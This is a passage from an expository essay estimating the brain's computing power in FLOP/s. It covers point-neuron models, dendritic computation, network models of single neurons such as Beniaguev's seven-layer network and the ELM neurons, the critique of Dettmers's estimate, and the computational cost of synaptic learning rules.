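All the totals in the table are for a program that recomputes every neuron at every step. Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate instead appears to count 1,200 FLOPs each time a neuron fires, enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model for one millisecond. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 10^11 neurons would then need only 1.2 × 10^13 to 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, 1,000 to 10,000 times less than running the same model continuously.

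That is probably too generous, because a program has to keep some track of the voltage to determine when to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model. But the tracking can take little compute. Suppose a program uses integrate-and-fire updates most of the time and switches to the Hodgkin–Huxley model for 5 milliseconds around each spike. At one spike per second, simulating a neuron takes 5,000 FLOP/s for the tracking and 6,000 for the spike. The total for the brain is 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 1% of what it takes to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model continuously. If the voltage also comes close to the threshold twice for every spike, and the program switches models each time, the total rises to 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

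The scheme works only if the extra detail in the compute-heavy model matters mainly near the threshold. In a neuron whose voltage oscillates between spikes, or one that fires when an inhibitory input ends, what happens well below the threshold determines when the next spike comes.

### Behaviours a model should reproduce

Izhikevich lists 20 ways that neurons respond to simple injected currents. Some neurons fire only once, at the start of an input, some fire in bursts, and some respond best to inputs at a particular frequency. Many cortical neurons delay their spikes by up to tens of milliseconds when the input is weak. His model can reproduce all 20 behaviours with different settings of the parameters a, b, c and d. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues summarise his results as showing that the Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduces at least 17 and the integrate-and-fire model only three.

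Izhikevich concludes that there is no excuse for simulating networks with the integrate-and-fire model unless one wants to prove theorems. His list of neuron behaviours is weaker evidence for an estimate of computing power, because the brain may not need everything neurons can do. Carlsmith thinks at least adaptation and input-dependent delays could plausibly matter for the brain's tasks, but Chris Eliasmith's brain models perform their tasks with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. If the missing behaviours do matter, the Izhikevich model could include them with less than three times as many FLOPs per step as the integrate-and-fire model.

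### How well do simple models predict spikes?

A more direct test is to give a neuron and a model the same input and compare their spikes. Carlsmith collected results from such tests, and the best-known ones involve models near the low-compute end of the table.

In 2005, Brette and Gerstner tested their adaptive exponential model against a more detailed model with realistic ion channels. They fed noisy synaptic conductances into both, and the simple model predicted 96% of the detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. This is good evidence that much of the detail in channel models is redundant. It is weaker evidence about real neurons, because the detailed model may be wrong.

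Predictions for real cells are less accurate. Gerstner and Richard Naud reported in 2009 that an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 59.6% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, and 81.6% of the spikes of an interneuron. Both cells were in tissue slices and received randomly varying currents.

A model can't be expected to score 100%, because a neuron's response varies even when its input is identical. Researchers therefore often divide the model's score by the neuron's own reliability. In 2014, Naud and colleagues injected noisy currents into both the cell body and the main dendrite of pyramidal cells and predicted the spikes with a two-part model. Dividing by reliability raised the model's score from 50% to 72%, which implies that repeated recordings from the same cell matched each other only about 69% of the time. In a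 2012 review, Naud and Gerstner reported that simple models capture 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells and 60 to 100% in fast-spiking interneurons.

Some results from sensory pathways are better. In a living animal, a threshold model predicted 90.5% of the spiking of a neuron in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. For retinal cells watching a natural film, Markus Meister reported an 80% correlation between the cells' responses and those of a model that takes a weighted sum and applies one non-linear function. Repeated responses of the same cell had a correlation of 85 to 90%. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other, but they support the view of Brunel, Hakim and Richardson, in *Single neuron dynamics and computation*, that refined threshold models describe neurons' inputs and outputs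 accurately.

The slice experiments are seriously limited because researchers usually inject current into the cell body, close to where the spike starts. This bypasses the dendrites, which may transform synaptic input before it reaches the cell body. Predicting the response to injected current therefore tests a model only on the last stage of computing when a neuron fires. Brette and Gerstner's test also bypassed the dendrites, since they applied the conductances directly to the model cell. Naud and colleagues included one dendritic site, but one electrode can't reproduce the pattern of input from thousands of synapses. Neurons in slices also receive almost none of the background activity they would receive in the brain.

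A model can also score well and still fail in an important way. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, pointed out to Carlsmith that the usual statistics don't account for what a signal means. A model could match a retinal cell's response to most of a scene but not its response to a tiger in the bushes. The proper test would be to replace the neuron with the model and see whether the brain still performs the task the neuron contributes to, but for most neurons nobody knows what that task is.

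### Is the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than enough?

There are several other reasons to think that the firing decision is simple. Dong Song, who builds models of the hippocampus, told Carlsmith that the effects of the Hodgkin–Huxley model's ion channels overlap so much that fewer equations could produce the same behaviour. Christiano argued from computer science that it is hard to name a function that this model would be useful for computing because of some property that simpler models lack. In artificial neural networks, programmers can often replace one non-linear function with another and get similar performance, which suggests that the exact shape of the response isn't critical, at least in those networks.

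Other experts argue that a neuron seems unlikely to need millions of operations because so little information passes through it. If it has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and each receives one spike per second at one of 1,000 distinguishable times, it takes in roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. By the same calculation, it sends out about 10. But the number of bits going in and out doesn't limit how much computation happens in between. RSA-240, a product of two primes, has about 800 bits, and factoring it took around 900 years of processor time. Neurons presumably don't factor large numbers, and Carlsmith thinks the argument may well be good, but nobody has used it to produce an estimate in FLOP/s.

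Expert opinion leans towards simple models but isn't unanimous. Anthony Zador believes that integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. Stephen Larson doubts this, based on his work on OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm. Common practice is weak evidence either way, since neuroscientists may choose a simple model because it is easier to run, fit to data and understand.

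Carlsmith's best guess is that a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, at 10^17 FLOP/s, is more than the brain's performance requires. The evidence supports him for point neurons, although solving even a simple model accurately may take 10^17 FLOP/s or more. The case for a much higher figure depends on whether the path from a neuron's synapses to its cell body performs computations that no point neuron model can include, even one that uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

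## Do dendrites make each neuron far more expensive?

Dendrites can add a tenth to the computation needed to model a neuron or multiply it by a million, depending on how the model treats them. Point neuron models leave out the dendrites, where neighbouring inputs can interact before their combined effect reaches the cell body. If the brain's performance depends on those interactions, a model has to compute them.

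Some interactions follow from a dendrite's shape and electrical resistance, and others from ion channels that open when the local voltage rises. When enough neighbouring synapses are active together, their NMDA receptors can produce a local surge of current, or NMDA spike. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* distinguishes these spikes, which occur in the outer branches, from calcium spikes, which spread more widely through the tuft of branches at the far end of the main dendrite. A spike that starts at the cell body can also travel back into the dendrites, and if it coincides with certain inputs there, the neuron may fire a burst.

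A common simplification treats each branch as a small neuron. According to *Multiclass Classification by Adaptive Network of Dendritic Neurons with Binary Synapses*, experiments and simulations indicate that inputs to different dendrites add up, while nearby inputs to the same dendrite combine along an S-shaped curve. Weak input to a branch therefore has little effect, moderate input has a disproportionately large effect, and the effect levels off when input is strong. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues tested a two-layer model of this kind against a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell. The two-layer model explained 94% of the variance in the simulated cell's responses, compared with 82% for a single-layer model.

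It is unclear how much this matters in a living brain. Carlsmith notes that many of the results come from tissue slices and that some effects may need particular patterns of input. But in 2017 Moore and colleagues found that dendrites in living animals spiked five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the brain's energy use. If so, the spikes probably do something useful, since energy is scarce.

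### The tree argument

Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith a general reason why dendrites shouldn't add much computation. Many forms of dendritic computation amount to applying a non-linear function to the sum of some of the neuron's inputs. Dendrites form a tree whose branches only merge on the way to the cell body, so a neuron can't have more of these functions than it has inputs.

Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, counting 1 FLOP for an addition and 10 for a non-linear function:

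- A point neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one function, which takes 1,010 FLOPs.
- With ten dendritic subunits, each subunit adds 100 inputs and applies a function, which takes 1,100 FLOPs in all.
- The cell body then adds the ten results and applies its own function. This takes another 20 FLOPs and brings the total to 1,120.

Each subunit adds 11 FLOPs. Even if every input had its own subunit, the extra computation would be 11,000 FLOPs, or about 11 times the original amount. This limit holds because dendrites form a tree, so every subunit can't receive every input the way units in artificial networks often do. Dendritic spikes that travel between branches complicate the argument, although the tree still restricts communication between them. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were sympathetic to the argument, but Shaul Druckmann was sceptical.

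The comparison depends on how one counts the synapses' FLOPs. The figure of 1,000 additions is based on every synapse needing a FLOP at every time step, whereas event-driven accounting counts FLOPs only for spikes. At one spike per second each, 1,000 synapses together receive an average of one spike per millisecond, so the point neuron needs 1 FLOP per millisecond for its synapses and 10 for its non-linear function. If the program still updates every subunit each millisecond, the subunits soon account for most of the computation. The last column of the table is for 10^11 neurons.

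| Subunits | FLOPs per ms, all synapses counted | FLOPs per ms, only spikes counted | Whole-brain FLOP/s, only spikes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 11 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 1,120 | 121 | 1.2 × 10^16 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 1,111 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| 1,000 | 12,010 | 11,011 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

Ten subunits add 11% to the first count but make the second 11 times as large, and 100 subunits make the second about 100 times as large. The subunits need the same arithmetic in both counts, but the second count starts from a smaller baseline. The tree argument still limits the total to about 10^18 FLOP/s with 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10^19 with 10,000, but the total can be more than 11 times an event-driven estimate for point neurons.

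The true figure could be far below the ceiling. Stephen Baccus recalled estimates by the neuroscientist Bartlett Mel that about five subunits would be enough, which by this count would take 6.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A program might also skip subunits that have had no recent input. Some active processes in dendrites may mainly stop distant inputs from fading on the way to the cell body, which would make the real neuron behave more like a point neuron. Li and colleagues showed in 2019 that a point neuron model can include interactions between branches by adding an extra current.

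### A seven-layer network for one neuron

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure is *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in *Neuron* in 2021. They fed spikes into the 1,278 synaptic inputs of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, and recorded its voltage and output spikes. They then trained artificial networks to predict both from the input, millisecond by millisecond.

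Accurate prediction required a network with seven layers, each computing 128 streams of numbers, called channels. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The difficulty therefore came from the NMDA receptors, not from the simulation's general level of detail.

Carlsmith worked out how much arithmetic the seven-layer network needs, and Beniaguev told him the estimate looked about right. It counts multiply-accumulates, each of which is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOPs. Each channel applies weights to 35 time steps of every stream it receives:

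- The first layer needs 1,278 inputs × 35 steps × 128 channels, or 5.7 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond.
- The other six need 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million.
- The total is about 10^7 per millisecond, or 10^10 per second, which is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron.
- For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

By this count the first layer accounts for 62% of the arithmetic, so comparing seven layers with one exaggerates the contribution of the NMDA receptors. The network with one hidden layer would need more than half as much arithmetic as the network with seven if it read the same 35 steps of input.

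Beniaguev and colleagues treat the size of their network as an upper bound, and they released their data so that others could look for a smaller network. They also tried to match the voltage and individual spikes very precisely, which may be more precision than the brain's performance requires. The network also imitates a simulated neuron, so the result may not hold for a real one if the simulation has the wrong mixture of NMDA receptors or the wrong input patterns.

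A network's size also doesn't establish what the neuron itself can do. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by teaching a real pyramidal cell to do something their network could do, such as classify handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models underestimate neurons. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

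The brain's energy supply is another reason to doubt the total. Carlsmith estimates that the brain consumes at most roughly 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP per second, so at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s each molecule would have to power the equivalent of ten FLOPs. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules for the equivalent of one FLOP. This is a judgement about how efficient biology can be, not a law of physics, but if it is right, the total can be no more than about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

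### Smaller networks for the same neuron

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) fitted Beniaguev's data with far smaller networks in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They suspected that the seven-layer network was so large because its design suited the task badly. It stores nothing from one moment to the next, so it has to process a window of past input again every millisecond. Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron stores a set of numbers, called memory units, that decay at different rates. Each millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer uses the synaptic inputs and the current memories to compute a change to each memory. Weighted sums of the memories then give the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike.

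The team measured spike prediction as the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random millisecond in which the cell fires than to one in which it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed 0.991 as good enough. An ELM neuron reached that score with 53,000 parameters, and an LSTM, a standard network with memory, reached it with 266,000. A variant called the Branch-ELM first adds up neighbouring inputs in 45 groups, much as branches of a dendrite might. It needed 8,104 parameters, and a version with 15 memory units and 5,329 parameters scored 0.9915.

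A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron fitted to the same data scored only 0.912. Point neuron models do quite well in the experiments that inject current at the cell body, but here the input was spread over the dendrites. The gap may be partly an artefact, since Spieler and colleagues suspect that their fitted integrate-and-fire neurons never reached the firing threshold. Still, the ELM neuron needed 10 to 20 memory units for accurate predictions, and it performed considerably worse without the hidden layer. The simulated cell therefore seems to do something that a single voltage with a threshold can't reproduce.

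Nearly every parameter in these networks is a weight used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, so the FLOP/s for one neuron is about 2,000 times the number of parameters.

| Network | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5.3 × 10^8 | 5.3 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
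| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

The smallest network lowers the total by a factor of almost 2,000, although it imitates the same cell.

Event-driven accounting lowers it further, because more than half of that network's parameters are synaptic weights that matter only when a spike arrives. All its synapses have the same time constant, 5 milliseconds, and its branches only add up their inputs, so synapses can share filters just as they can in a point neuron. Each of the 30 hidden units needs one running total of its synaptic input. The work per neuron is then roughly as follows:

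- Passing 15 memories to 30 hidden units takes 450 multiplications and 450 additions per millisecond, or 900 FLOPs.
- Passing the results back to the memories takes another 900.
- The outputs, the decay of the stored values and the non-linear functions take about 400, which brings the total to 2,200 FLOPs per millisecond.
- Each arriving spike adds one weight to each of the 30 running totals. At 1,160 spikes per second this takes 35,000 FLOP/s, less than 2% of the rest.

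For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than twice the 1.2 × 10^17 that Hodgkin–Huxley point neurons need. The same method would save much less computation in the seven-layer network, because it would make only the first layer's share negligible. The other six layers would still need 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

These networks share the other limits of Beniaguev's study. They imitate a simulated rodent cell, and human neurons may be more complex. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a review, gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3, compared with 5.5 millimetres for rodent ones. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, who include Beniaguev, argued in 2026 that human cortical neurons are functionally more complex because of the shape of their dendrites and the non-linearity of their synapses. If a human neuron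 needed twice as many memory units, the arithmetic between memories and hidden units would increase fourfold and the total would be about 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. However, many of the brain's neurons are much smaller than a layer 5 pyramidal cell, which could lower the total.

The threshold of 0.991 is also a choice. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026), larger ELM neurons predicted the simulated cell's voltage with steadily smaller errors. The part of the error that a larger model can remove fell as a power of the number of parameters across a hundredfold range of sizes. So no one size stands out as the cell's true complexity, and a stricter threshold would require a larger network. But a very strict threshold is hard to justify, because the brain's neurons don't repeat their own spikes exactly when they receive the same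 input twice.

In the same paper, the team tested whether complex neurons are useful in a network by connecting ELM neurons and training them to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. With a fixed number of parameters, neurons of intermediate complexity did better than many simple neurons or a few very complex ones. When the team quadrupled the number of parameters, the best design changed from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 with 25. Intermediate complexity was also best when the team limited FLOPs instead. This is some evidence that the brain's complicated neurons are an efficient design, although the team cautions that it tested only one kind of artificial neuron and that the number of parameters doesn't measure metabolic energy use.

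These results make 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s a reasonable allowance for detailed dendrites in every neuron. If a few subunits are enough, the figure is closer to 10^16. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest uncertainty in the computation needed for firing decisions. But when he wrote, the seven-layer network was the only result of its kind, and later networks remove most of the support it gave for 10^21.

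### Dettmers's estimate

Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, had reached a similar total by a different method. In a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, he estimated that the brain performs at least 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s and used the figure to argue that a technological singularity is unlikely this century. He compared each neuron to a convolutional network, an artificial network that applies small filters across an image. In his analogy, the filters run along dendritic branches and over recent time steps. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, published a reply in 2021 that examined each term of the calculation.

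| Term | Value | Byrnes's response |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 | Accepts it |
| Time steps per second | 200 | Accepts it as roughly right |
| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 | Notes a lower estimate but lets it stand |
| Past time steps for each synapse | 5 | Should be about 1 |
| Dendritic branches per neuron | 250 (50 dendrites with 5 branches each) | Should be added to the synapses, not multiplied by them |
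| Past time steps for each branch | 5 | Should be about 1 |

Multiplying synapses by branches means doing a separate calculation for every synapse-branch pair, even when the synapse is on a different dendrite. Byrnes argues that a branch needs only a summary of distant activity, such as whether another dendrite is spiking. A program can therefore process each synapse once, combine the results within each branch, and then combine the branches. As in the earlier tree argument, this replaces 10,000 × 250 = 2.5 million operations with 10,000 + 250 = 10,250, about 244 times fewer.

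The two factors of 5 represent effects that linger after an input arrives. Dettmers chose five steps because people take 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object consciously, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of video at 30 frames per second. But each frame lasts 33 milliseconds, while each step lasts 5 milliseconds at 200 steps per second, so the formula uses two different step lengths. Byrnes makes the more basic objection that a program can store the neuron's current state, which already includes the effects of earlier inputs, and update it at each step without reprocessing those inputs. The ELM neuron later provided a practical example.

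Byrnes lowers the figure by roughly another factor of ten because most synapses have received no spike in the previous few hundred milliseconds. In all, his reductions make it about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's. He asks readers not to treat 10^21 divided by 50,000 as his own estimate, because he is only arguing against the original figure.

His objections to multiplying synapses by branches and to recounting past time steps are convincing, and together they account for most of the reduction. The value of 200 may also be too high if it is a firing rate. Earlier in the post, Dettmers gives 200 spikes per second as the average firing rate in Ray Kurzweil's estimate, which is hundreds of times the limit Lennie calculated from energy use. Byrnes instead reads 200 as the number of time steps per second, which would be unremarkable. The figure of 50 dendrites per neuron is also hard to reconcile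 with Dettmers's own total of 300 billion dendrites in the adult brain, or three to four per neuron.

Dettmers calls his figure a lower bound because it omits much of the cell's biology, including protein signalling and changes in which genes are active. Byrnes replies that a biologically complicated process can still be simple to compute. For example, neurons produce rhythms through circuits that have puzzled neuroscientists for generations, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single sine function.

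Carlsmith describes a similar case in dendrites. Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions. The complex electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body appears to compute logarithms, multiply and add, which a program could do directly. But such shortcuts can miss part of what a circuit does. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce rhythms that control the stomach muscles, and simple models reproduce these rhythms well. Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that some of its biological detail helps it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do.

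## What do learning and slower signals add?

All the figures so far are for a brain whose synaptic weights stay fixed. Changing the weights adds a few FLOPs per synaptic event under the simplest learning rules, and a thousand or more if a program has to update every synapse at every time step.

People can learn to drive or to speak a new language, so a computer that matches the brain has to be able to learn too. Carlsmith argues that acquiring a skill, even over years, is one of the brain's tasks. An estimate can leave learning out if it covers only things a person already knows how to do, such as tying shoes. It can also leave out the slower forms of plasticity for the many tasks that end before those forms have any effect. Short-term plasticity is harder to leave out, because it acts within a second or so and may help people keep things in mind. Neurons may store some memories without any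 plasticity, as patterns of firing among fixed synapses, and the estimate already includes that firing.

Synapses change in strength, and how easily they change can vary. Neurons also adjust their own electrical properties, such as the threshold for firing, and they grow and lose synapses. Neuroscientists have no agreed model of how these changes produce learning, so anyone estimating the brain's computing power has to work out how much computation various candidate learning rules would require.

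### Hebbian and spike-timing rules

Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse changes according to the activity of the neurons on its two sides, typically strengthening when both are active together. A three-factor rule adds a third signal, such as one for reward:

**change in weight = learning rate × sending activity × receiving activity × reward**

This takes three multiplications and one addition to update the weight, for a total of four FLOPs. Carlsmith estimates that such rules take roughly 3 to 5 FLOPs per update, or 3 to 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s if each of the brain's 10^14 synaptic events per second causes one update. Chris Eliasmith uses a rule of this type in his brain models, and Anthony Zador expects its general outline to be correct.

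Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which Brette and colleagues used in their tests of learning, applies the Hebbian idea to individual spikes. A program can track the timing with traces, which are numbers that jump by 1 when a neuron fires and then decay. With x as the sending neuron's trace and y as the receiving neuron's, the rule is:

**when a spike arrives, w decreases by A × y**

**when the receiving neuron fires, w increases by B × x**

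Suppose the traces decay with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and B is 0.01. If the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds after a spike arrives, x has fallen to 0.607 by then, so the weight increases by 0.0061.

All of a neuron's outgoing synapses can share its x, and all its incoming synapses can share its y. Each synapse then needs two FLOPs when a spike arrives and two when the receiving neuron fires. On average these happen about equally often, so the rule takes about 4 FLOPs per synaptic event. Many versions also make the change depend on the current weight, which adds an operation or two. A program needs the weight and the traces only when spikes occur, so it can skip the time in between without changing the result (Stapmanns, Hahne and colleagues, 2020, *Event-based update of synapses in voltage-based learning rules*).

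Simulating short-term plasticity takes 30 or 40 FLOPs per event if the program calculates two exponentials each time. But if all of a neuron's outgoing synapses recover at the same rates, the program can calculate the exponentials once per spike and reuse them for thousands of synapses, leaving only a few operations for each. Carlsmith's best guess is at least a few FLOPs per event.

### Rules that depend on voltage

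Some learning rules use the receiving neuron's voltage, which keeps changing between spikes. In a rule that Claudia Clopath and colleagues published in 2010, a synapse weakens according to the neuron's recent voltage when a spike arrives, so the program can calculate the weakening then. Strengthening also depends on the voltage between spikes, but only while that voltage is above a threshold, which happens around the receiving neuron's own spikes. The program therefore has to store the voltage only for short periods.

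A 2014 learning rule by Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn requires more computation. The dendrite learns to predict how fast the cell body fires, and the synapses change in proportion to the error. The prediction is a continuous rate but the firing consists of separate spikes, so the error never disappears and every time step contributes to the synaptic change.

A program can still postpone the work by storing the neuron's voltage history and letting each synapse read it when its next spike arrives. But postponing the arithmetic doesn't remove it, as Stapmanns and colleagues' formulas make clear. For a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second, 1-millisecond steps give these counts for one second:

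| Method | Visits to synapses | Weight-change calculations | Updates to the stored history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every synapse at every step | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Wait for spikes | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Wait for spikes and share the calculations | 1,000 | 1,000 | up to 1,000,000 |

Sharing works when the weight change is the sending neuron's trace multiplied by a factor that depends only on the receiving neuron. The program can then add up the receiving neuron's part once for all its synapses, if they have the same delay. It also has to update a stored total for each recent spike time, but these updates are usually simpler than the calculations they replace. In tests with both rules, the two methods that wait for spikes ran much faster than the one that updates every synapse at every step. The speedup comes partly from visiting synapses less often, so it doesn't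 measure a saving in FLOPs.

One calculation per millisecond at each of 10^14 synapses comes to 10^17 per second, or 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s if each takes one multiplication and one addition. A program can skip most of these calculations because the sending neuron's trace soon fades. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, less than 1% of the trace is left after 100 milliseconds. If the program ignores what remains, it does 100 calculations per synaptic event. At one event per second at each synapse, that is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, even without sharing.

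Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, tested whether a network still learns when its synapses are updated only as spikes arrive. They used a three-factor rule called e-prop, in which each synapse keeps a record of its recent contribution to the neuron's activity and an error signal turns that record into a weight change. The original program calculated these changes at every time step. The new version calculates them from stored histories when a spike arrives.

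The two versions learned to generate a pattern equally well. In a classification task, their errors at first differed by little more than rounding error. Larger differences appeared later, because a tiny change in a weight can add or remove a spike, but these differences didn't prevent learning. The team ran the new version on networks of up to 2 million neurons. As with the voltage rules, waiting for spikes postpones much of the arithmetic without removing it, because the synapses still add up contributions from the stored steps.

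### Gradient descent

Most AI models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error and then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The calculation works backwards through the network from its output. Carlsmith treats this backward pass as needing about as much computation as the forward pass, so learning doubles the total.

Machine-learning researchers usually count the backward pass as twice as much computation as the forward pass, so learning triples the total. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Its forward pass takes a million multiplications and about a million additions, or 2 million FLOPs. The backward pass takes another 2 million to work out the error at the layer's inputs and 2 million to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. The total is 6 million FLOPs,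 plus a little for changing the weights.

Doubling and tripling differ little here, but both multipliers assume that the backward pass can skip as much computation as the forward pass. It may not be able to, because spikes are rare but errors may be present at most neurons most of the time. Passing errors back through 10^14 synapses ten times per second, at 2 FLOPs each, takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 20 times the simplest estimate for transmission. Doing it every millisecond takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. E-prop avoids this by sending error signals directly from the output neurons to the other neurons, instead of back through every synapse.

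Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does anything like gradient descent. Konrad Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards all favoured estimates in this range when Carlsmith consulted them. A simpler method, node perturbation, makes random changes and keeps those that lead to reward. It needs less computation per step but more steps as the network grows, and Richards thinks people learn from less data than it would require. Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error. Representing that curvature in full means tracking how every pair of weights interacts, which takes about 10^28 values for 10^14 weights. Paul Christiano considered it extremely implausible that the brain uses such a method.

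### Synapses with several variables

A synapse that changes easily learns quickly but soon overwrites old memories, while one that resists change keeps old memories but stores new ones weakly. In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) addressed this by giving each model synapse a chain of variables that change at different speeds. They compare the chain to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The level in the first beaker represents the synaptic weight, and learning adds or removes liquid there. Liquid then flows slowly between the first beaker and the others, so the levels in the later beakers record older changes and pull the weight back towards its earlier values.

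In earlier models with realistic limits on synaptic strength, memory lifetime grew at best with the square root of the number of synapses, so four times as many synapses at most doubled it. In Benna and Fusi's model, four times as many synapses make memories last almost four times as long, and the number of variables per synapse grows only with the logarithm of the memory's lifetime. Their simulations of this use 4 to 10 variables per synapse. The result applies to random, unrelated memories and an ideal observer who can read every synapse, so a real brain might gain less.

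For the variable u_k, with neighbours on both sides, each update is:

**change in u_k = a_k × (u_(k−1) − u_k) + b_k × (u_(k+1) − u_k)**

Neighbouring variables can share a subtraction, so each variable needs about five FLOPs per update: one subtraction, two multiplications and two additions. A chain of ten takes 50 FLOPs per update and a chain of 30 takes 150. But each beaker is twice as large as the one before and the tube leading out of it is half as wide, so its level changes about four times more slowly. If the program updates each variable a quarter as often as the previous one, the total is 5 + 1.25 + 0.31 + ..., which stays below 7 FLOPs per event for a chain of any length.

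Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018) showed in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* that the model can be useful. They replaced each weight in a network with a chain of 30 variables and trained the network alternately on two simple games, balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling objects. According to the 2024 review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, this network relearned a game faster after switching, while one with ordinary weights failed to relearn the pole task. The chain was probably longer than necessary, since Kaplanis and colleagues wanted its slowest variable to outlast about 2^25 updates, and by their formulas ten variables would have been enough.

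Carlsmith gives a very uncertain range of 2 to 30 times the computation for a synapse with one parameter. He notes that the 30 variables increased Kaplanis and colleagues' run time by a factor of only 1.5 to 2, but this probably reflects their training method more than the synapses. The network learned from batches of 64 examples, and the program updated the chains once per batch, taking one large step instead of 64 small ones. At 6 FLOPs per weight for each example, a batch takes 384 FLOPs per weight, and the chain adds only 150. A brain whose synapses change one spike at a time would not do 384 FLOPs of other work per update, so the chain would increase its computation by a larger factor.

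The table gives the computation that each rule adds, assuming 10^14 synapses and 10^14 synaptic events per second.

| Learning rule | FLOPs per synaptic event | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian or three-factor | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 × 10^14 |
| Spike timing, with shared traces | about 4 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Short-term plasticity, with separate exponentials | 30 to 40 | 3 to 4 × 10^15 |
| Benna and Fusi, slower variables updated less often | about 7 | 7 × 10^14 |
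| Benna and Fusi, ten variables updated at every event | 50 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Voltage rule, first 100 ms after each spike | 200 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Voltage rule, every millisecond | 2,000 | 2 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith uses 1 to 100 FLOPs per event for learning, the same range as for transmission. This range includes Sarpeshkar's figure of 10 and most of the rules in the table, but not voltage rules without sharing.

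### Are slow processes cheap?

Much learning happens slowly, which is one reason to expect it to add little. In adult mice, 3 to 5% of the spines in various parts of the cortex turned over in two weeks. If 5% of 10^14 human synapses did the same, there would be about 4 million changes per second, compared with 10^14 synaptic events per second. Even at a million FLOPs per change, this would require only 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. New neurons are rarer still, with adults forming hundreds per day or fewer.

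The argument is weaker for the chemistry inside synapses. This chemistry often takes seconds, but the average synapse receives only one spike every one to ten seconds, so the chemistry may change as often as spikes arrive. Updating one chemical variable ten times per second at every synapse takes 10^15 FLOP/s for each FLOP in the update. Carlsmith also points out that a rare change may depend on variables that need frequent updates. For instance, a synapse might strengthen only after many pairs of spikes, but the program still has to time each pair to within a few milliseconds.

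Slow processes need little computation if they are rare, if many synapses share them, or if a formula can replace simulating the time between updates. Activating genes usually takes minutes and affects a whole cell, so it probably needs little computation. Chemical reactions that differ at every synapse may need more.

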